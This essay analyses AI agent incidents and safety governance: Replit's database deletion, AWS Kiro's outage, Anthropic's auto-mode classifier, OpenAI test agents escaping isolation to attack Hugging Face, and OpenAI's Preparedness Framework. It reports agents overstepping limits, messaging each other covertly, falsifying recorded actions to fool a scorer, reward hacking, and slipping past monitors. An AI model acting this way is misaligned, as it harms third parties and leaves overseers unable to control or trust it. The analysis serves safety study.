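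When questioned, Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases matters most because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

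### Kiro at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage in mid-December 2025. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a summary of the newspaper's report.

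By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, and such changes normally need a second person's approval. But the Financial Times reported that AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions, and that the engineer did not need a colleague's approval. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

In its public reply, Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not to AI. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change, and it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's report of a second incident at AWS "entirely false". However, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

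The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's reply implies. Giving an engineer too much access violates least privilege, with or without an agent. An agent makes that mistake more dangerous because it inherits the access and chooses its own steps, so it may use a permission the engineer would never have used. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, distinguish blaming a person for an error from changing the surrounding system so that inevitable errors do less harm. Amazon blamed a person, but it also changed the system by adding peer review.

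Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* relayed a report that experienced staff would now have to review AI-assisted changes.

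Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement. It said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and that none had involved AI-written code. If so, the March incidents are poor evidence that coding agents cause outages. Treadwell's note is better evidence of a different problem, that Amazon had spread the tools before settling the rules for using them.

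### Fewer prompts and automatic checks

Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue by taking most decisions away from the user. In its "auto mode", the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A separate AI model, the classifier, reviews most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot influence its decision. A fast filter flags doubtful actions, and a slower stage then reasons about them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user.

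The slower stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system blocked only 0.4%. Anthropic also tested 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. Because the sample is small, the true rate for the full system could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

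Auto mode launched as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. In August 2026 the company made it the default for individual and team subscribers. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic had measured what the old safeguard contributed before replacing it, as Waymo did with its operators. This distinguishes the change from the drift Vaughan described, though the two look similar. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

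The experiment compares the classifier with people who were mostly clicking through approval prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a considerably higher miss rate than the published 17%, particularly because file edits escaped the classifier's review. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

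With fewer prompts, users can give more attention to the decisions that remain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems in which people review plans before execution and the software flags irreversible actions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This works for files, but it cannot undo the leak of a password.

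### Rehberger's argument and the case for looser rules

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes and endorses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI products. Rehberger argues that vendors let language models take consequential actions even though the models do not follow instructions reliably. The danger is greatest with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Most of the time nothing bad happens, and companies relax their oversight. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

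A record without incidents is even weaker evidence about attacks than about accidents, because attackers choose their timing and may have little reason to act until many companies have given their agents access to something valuable. Willison wondered in December 2025 whether anyone would care without a case that made headlines. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI research model compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, though Lemieux and Abouzeid note that no human directed the attack.

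Companies can get better evidence by having someone attack their systems. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's automatic review. The result for Claude is encouraging but limited. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. The attacks were also tuned to an older Claude model, and an attacker who tuned them to the current models might do better.

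One can argue against Rehberger that some early rules were too strict and that companies learned this by using them. For example, Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes, which confine an agent to certain files, often blocked legitimate tests and builds, and that repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox pushed users to switch it off. A looser rule can protect users better than a strict one if they are less likely to disable it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These users still supervise the agent, though the finding does not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

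This defence works for a company that tests a safeguard before relaxing it. It is much weaker for a developer who clicks "don't ask again" after a month without problems, because that month is the developer's only evidence.

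## OpenAI's sealed test environment and the warnings of summer 2026

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack before it decides which safeguards they need. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known weakness and has to break into it. To learn the most a model can do, OpenAI runs the test without the filters that normally stop customers from using its models for cyberattacks. It relied on isolation instead. OpenAI (2026) described "a highly isolated environment" in which agents could install software through an internal package service but had no other network access.

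OpenAI therefore relied on isolation to compensate for the missing filters, and it had little to fall back on if isolation failed. The company had software that searched its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly on its employees' coding agents, not on research work.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had already seen signs of trouble three times, and each time the work continued or soon restarted. OpenAI described these events in a technical report that August.

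### Late May: forbidden internet access during training

The first signs came from training runs in which OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work separately and many to work offline. On 12 May, one agent left a note on the package service asking other agents for a file it could not find. Others discovered the notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the unauthorized access.

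Carrying on probably looked reasonable to that team. Models in training often find unintended ways to score well, known as reward hacking, and most cases are simple shortcuts such as finding an answer on a public website. OpenAI's rules on internet access also varied between runs, and it did not intend to release the research models it was training. An agent's online search for a missing file could easily have looked like a training flaw instead of a security breach. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

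It is unclear what the team did next. Lemieux and Abouzeid write in one place that escalation failed to produce an adequate response, and in another that nobody escalated the signals. The difference matters because getting a company to act on its employees' reports requires a different remedy from getting employees to report.

Letting the training continue lost time and may also have reinforced unwanted behaviour. The model behind most of the July attack trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that, in a training run that contributed to this model, agents increasingly probed its infrastructure and contacted each other without permission, and it believes that training reinforced the probing. Unlike a test car, a model in training can change from run to run, so tolerating a behaviour may make it more common.

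### 27 June: the test keeps running

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a Saturday, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. They advised that stopping the run "was not required".

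OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The alert most likely seemed innocent, because OpenAI had instructed the agents to hack and a tool that looks for hacking would naturally raise an alarm. The staff also appear to have missed the administrator access, which responders found only on 5 July.

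But the staff did know that agents were communicating and moving around the network even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They traced the alert to a test, which showed where the activity came from but not whether it was still confined to the test.

The staff's advice also put the burden of proof on the case for stopping the run. Without proof of danger, they concluded that they did not have to stop. If the rule had instead required evidence that the agents were still contained, the staff's own findings would have counted against continuing.

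### The restart on 7 July

The agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline. By 6 July they had revoked the credentials that the agents had misused, blocked the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the service. They also reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had regained internet access by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

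Continuing was easier to defend after this repair than on 27 June, because responders had found and fixed a specific fault. Three of the agents' attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, which would have reassured anyone who checked. But OpenAI had committed to keeping the agents isolated, and the repair showed only that one way out was closed. Agents had already exploited two weaknesses in the same service within about a month, so it was reasonable to expect a third. Waymo made a similar mistake when it returned its cars to the freeways after fixes that later failed.

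According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' message exchange or its significance. The post contrasts this with what an internal team had seen in late May. According to the technical report, on-call staff had connected the June alert to the message exchange just eight days before the leaders took up the outage. The information was therefore not passed on within OpenAI's incident response, as well as between parts of the company.

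Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits this well. Readers of OpenAI's account could also miss the episode, because the decision of 27 June appears in neither the post's timeline nor the technical report's table of key events.

### Detection on 19 July and disclosure on 21 July

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

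At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts. Staff connected it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it had made the connection, but 54 days passed between the forbidden internet access on 26 May and the alert that led to an effective response. OpenAI then accepted disruption that nobody had accepted in June. It introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", shut down the family of models responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. Stopping a single test run on 27 June would have been far less disruptive.

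### OpenAI's explanation and the outside assessment

OpenAI's explanation is that the behaviour was new and that the responsible leaders did not learn of its significance. The company describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, but concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, treating the technical report as evidence that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

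The novelty argument is partly right. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. But people could know this without expecting a model to attack a company in the middle of a test, and few would have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate. Still, OpenAI's staff could have stopped without predicting any of this, by treating any breach of isolation as a reason to pause until they understood it. By July, the company had already experienced a breach, though this may have been new to the people handling the outage.

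OpenAI also allowed outsiders from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The investigators accepted no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

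Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway. OpenAI had written in July that the agents were after the solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly looking for clues about how it was scored.

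These findings provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's managers made reasonable decisions. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreed questions covered the models, their instructions and their behaviour, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. The decision of 27 June fell within the period, but none of the questions covered why staff had let the test run.

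OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They add that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. The company's own account is still the main evidence of what its staff knew and decided.

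Lemieux and Abouzeid are cautious about calling this another case of normalisation of deviance. They write that this "remains a hypothesis", because one episode at each organisation cannot show repeated acceptance. They are more willing to describe the seven weeks between the first message and the outage as an incubation period in Turner's sense.

OpenAI continued or restarted its work three times in six weeks, but a team in May, on-call staff in June and incident leaders in July seem to have dealt with the problem separately, each knowing only part of what had happened. OpenAI's published record better supports the simpler diagnosis that warnings stayed in separate places and the default was to carry on. It does not show that any one group gradually came to accept the problem, as NASA's managers did with O-ring erosion.

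### Staff accounts of pressure to release

Months before the incident, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI took no additional security measures in response.

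Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reports that an OpenAI spokesman told the Times the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

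The substance of the warning is well supported. OpenAI's own report confirms the gap in its monitoring of research work. The Times also saw the messages, so the complaint does not depend on what employees remembered after the attack.

It is less certain that a release deadline caused the decisions in June and July. The model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and the on-call staff of 27 June may not have known about the emails. Pressure could still have mattered indirectly. If executives had already refused to slow testing for better monitoring, the people responding to an alert would have had fewer tools and perhaps less reason to think a pause would be welcome.

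The emails also complicate OpenAI's explanation that signals did not reach the responsible leaders, because some leaders had received a general warning about monitoring, though not a report that agents had escaped. Better reporting channels would not have helped with that warning, which executives had already received and answered by pointing to the schedule.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and testing. The most severe alerts, such as one for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also developing a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page.

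The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to pause the test, whereas on 27 June it was a reason to continue. The burden of proof now falls on anyone who wants the test to go on. A responder who wants to stop doesn't have to prove that the agents have escaped or estimate how much damage they might do, a protection Roger Boisjoly lacked on the eve of the *Challenger* launch.

Pausing by default makes sense even when a real escape is unlikely. Suppose a pause delays testing by one day, while letting a real escape continue does as much harm as a 100-day delay. Pausing is then the better choice whenever the chance of a real escape exceeds 1%. A responder who has spent half an hour on a severe alert without explaining it can rarely be 99% sure that it is harmless.

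On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop ExploitGym. In that time, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys. If the alert had triggered the new rule, its time limit would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the first of these events.

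It is less certain that the rule would have helped on 27 June. That day's alert correctly identified unusual activity, but staff could have dismissed it as a false alarm, reasoning that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to count an alert as false only when staff can show that the agents are still inside their boundary. The June alert also came from a network security tool, whereas OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its monitoring of model reasoning. A separate protocol is meant to cover misbehaviour that employees themselves notice, as the team did in May.

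A rule about stopping also doesn't settle when to start again. Responders took the compromised service offline on 5 July, and the trouble came from the restart two days later. OpenAI plans to clarify who can approve restoring an activity after an incident. It also needs to decide what evidence that person must have. A list of repaired faults would not be enough, since OpenAI had such a list at the 7 July restart.

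Responders also need records they can trust. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small trials, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators, and the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Even so, a responder with half an hour to clear an alert should not rely on the recorded actions alone.

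OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company has improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate may overstate how well it would detect unfamiliar behaviour. Better detection is also not enough on its own, since the test continued after OpenAI's tools detected something on 27 June.

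False alarms will also put the rule under pressure. If staff have to interrupt valuable work for them several times a week, they may start clearing alerts as automatically as developers approve an agent's routine commands. OpenAI could watch for this by recording how long staff take to clear each alert and having someone outside the project review a sample of the decisions.

### Anthropic's unchecked isolation

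Anthropic had a more basic problem with isolation. Between July and September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that in all four cases, the instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models had no barrier to defeat. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

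Someone could have exposed the error by trying to open a public web page from inside the test environment before each exercise. Instead, the people running the exercises assumed that the isolation they had described was in place. Like Replit's code freeze, the isolation depended on an instruction instead of a technical limit, but here the instruction was also false. It may have made matters worse, because a model told it is offline has some reason to treat a real company's system as part of the simulation.

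Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. On 30 July, it reported three incidents and described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. A later search found a fourth incident that the first scan had missed. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation.

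One research model stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic repeated the exercises, newer models still acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic can't count on a model to notice a missing barrier and hold back, so someone has to check the barrier before the test begins.

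## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the delay of GPT-6 Astra

Besides isolating its models during tests, OpenAI has a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without further safeguards. The policy is an if-then commitment that covers a few dangerous abilities. In August 2026, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that a new model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the policy's highest danger level. The company paused some of its work on the model, then released it on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

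### How the framework works

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applied to Astra. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research.

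Each category has two thresholds. A model with High ability significantly increases an existing danger, while a model with Critical ability creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
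- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

For a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before release and tighter security during development. In cybersecurity, it must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

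Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders appointed by the chief executive or a delegate. The panel judges whether the model has reached a threshold, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or delegate then decides, and may do so without the panel, so the panel has no authority to stop a release. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

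OpenAI's framework listed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, and a 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response. OpenAI expected, but did not firmly promise, to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The delay meant that OpenAI had to settle the safety standard when it already had a model to apply it to, which design-time commitments are supposed to prevent.

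### What OpenAI changed after 2023

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework in December 2023. The second version differs in several ways that matter for Critical models.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical hacking ability, first condition | Zero-day exploits "across all software projects" | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
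| Further development | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to High or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards; those in place must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Release | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to Medium or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on conditions |
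| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | Given lower priority than continuous testing of safeguards |

The new definition made the Critical level easier to reach, because a model no longer has to defeat all software to qualify, but the release standard became vaguer. OpenAI had originally planned to repeat its capability tests on the safeguarded model and see whether the score fell far enough. It later called this approach flawed, with some justification, since a model that refuses dangerous requests will score low even if a determined user can persuade it to comply. However, the new standard, "sufficiently minimize", doesn't specify a level that an outsider could check.

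OpenAI now gives drills lower priority than it did in 2023, when it wanted to rehearse its response to an emergency and to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". A drill might have revealed whether managers would stop an expensive training run, whereas testing safeguards only shows whether an attacker can get past them.

The provision on rivals applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements in the same area, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

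The case for this clause is that one company's caution prevents little harm once a similar tool is available elsewhere. The conditions should also stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards, since each would have to remain the more careful one. A careless company without such a clause could still lower the standard, because the worse its safeguards were, the less OpenAI would add to the total risk by relaxing its own, and the more easily OpenAI could meet the condition on overall risk. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

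OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 repeats the 2025 definition of Critical hacking ability. OpenAI wrote this companion document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI also said that it had sometimes, as a precaution, treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

### What the text guarantees

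In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined how much OpenAI's framework binds anyone. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for its users, to sort the framework's provisions by whether each one allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action. Only demands and refusals leave no way around them. They applied this scheme to the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee, and compared the framework's tracked risks with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature.

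They find that OpenAI requests evaluations in only three of the 24 categories and requires none. They also find that it encourages the release of models with "Medium" abilities, because the 2025 version of its framework dropped that level and attached no safeguards to it, and that it allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models against the advisory group's recommendation. The framework prohibits only attempts by the group to block the chief executive.

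The last finding is the strongest, and the framework's wording confirms it. The claim about Medium models is weaker, because the 2023 version already permitted their release. In cybersecurity, Medium meant something like halving the time a skilled attacker needs for key tasks, which is well short of causing a catastrophe alone. The finding that OpenAI demands nothing rests partly on the observation that the framework is only a PDF file. Every voluntary policy fails that test, so the test cannot distinguish a strict policy from a loose one.

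Coggins and colleagues also write that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee, citing a 2024 announcement, but he had left the committee in September of that year. They acknowledge that they studied one document and three actors, and did not systematically examine how regulation or competition affects the document's use. Their method can identify what OpenAI was free to do with Astra, but can't predict which option it would choose.

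### Had earlier models already reached Critical?

The dispute over the Critical threshold began before OpenAI said anything about Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale and which OpenAI had rated High, had taken part in the Hugging Face attack along with an unreleased research prototype. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several safety experts, the attack appeared to meet the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said this followed from a plain reading of the definition, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits together.

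Johnson also saw how OpenAI might disagree. The first condition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. That condition also refers to many systems, but the attack was mainly on one company. The second condition fits better, since nobody had directed the attack, but it applies only if Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, a term OpenAI's framework doesn't define.

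OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating and said it was reviewing the incident. On 7 August it repeated that earlier models, including Sol, had been High, but it gave no separate rating for the prototype. It had already shut the prototype down, so the question mattered most for Sol. OpenAI's practice was to assume that a model had reached a threshold if it could not rule that out. If OpenAI had applied this practice to the July models, it would have needed evidence that they fell short of Critical, and it published none at the time.

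A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. Critics said the company had skipped the required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also operate alone for long periods. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, but not as a condition for the safeguards. OpenAI's interpretation is possible but not the most natural one, and OpenAI itself decided which interpretation to apply.

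### What OpenAI stopped and what it continued

Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It gave further details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Together, the three statements describe partial pauses with different causes and lengths. Several concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score.

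| Activity | What OpenAI did | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped them immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Restored limited code execution "fairly quickly", then reviewed runs one by one |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Stopped it after the incident | Two weeks |
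| Astra work below the new security standard | Announced a pause on 7 August | Varied; many Astra and other hacking-related runs remained paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run, for future versions of Astra | Held it back | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Smaller-scale training and tests under stricter controls | Continued or resumed them after the two-week pause | Ongoing on 18 August |
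| Other research and customer products | Continued them | No general pause |

OpenAI did not give the exact dates of the two-week pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time the company had halted any part of AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI did not halt work completely. The framework required a complete halt only for a Critical model, and only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. In early August OpenAI had not yet formally rated Astra as Critical, so it could defend pausing only the work that fell short of the new security standard. But it had described that standard only in outline, so outsiders could not check whether it was strict enough for the rest of the work to continue.

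On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating. In the same statement, it judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The public version came out two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. At launch, OpenAI blocked that version from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and a small group of testers received the advanced hacking abilities.

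### Whether the threshold caused the delay

The best evidence that the written commitment mattered is that OpenAI did not dispute the rating. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra had not mastered exploits "of all severity levels". It instead relied on tests by experts in which Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

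In August, OpenAI also treated an unresolved doubt as a reason to restrict Astra. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, the reverse of what its on-call staff had done on 27 June. OpenAI did not invoke its clause on rivals in any of these announcements, although Anthropic had released a model with strong hacking abilities in June. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading laboratory to slow one of its models over hacking risks.

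OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The restrictions also affected a product OpenAI badly wanted to sell. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) describes sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue for the company, which was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

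The Hugging Face attack makes it hard to say how much of the delay the framework caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. If that two-week pause began when OpenAI discovered the attack, around 20 July, it ended before anyone concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but the attack would have put it under pressure to tighten security even without a framework.

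The measures specific to Astra are better evidence of the framework's effect. After 7 August, OpenAI monitored Astra whenever it used tools, which it had previously required only during training and tests. It also imposed its strictest security on all Astra work. OpenAI attributed both steps to the possible Critical rating. The framework therefore probably lengthened the delay and made the safeguards stricter, but there is little reason to think it caused the two-week pause.

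### Who judged the safeguards

Even if the framework helped to start the delay, OpenAI alone decided when to end it. It had also written the definition of Critical, chosen the Safety Advisory Group and set the standard for release. Outsiders contributed evidence, and OpenAI had promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but it did not need their agreement to release the model. OpenAI's statements of 1 and 3 September do not report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. The speed of the release is a weaker reason for suspicion, because OpenAI had been working on the safeguards for weeks and a longer wait would not by itself have improved them.

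OpenAI's results are encouraging in some respects. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, though real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also uses automated filters and watches for suspicious accounts, but these would have to catch many of the harmful requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

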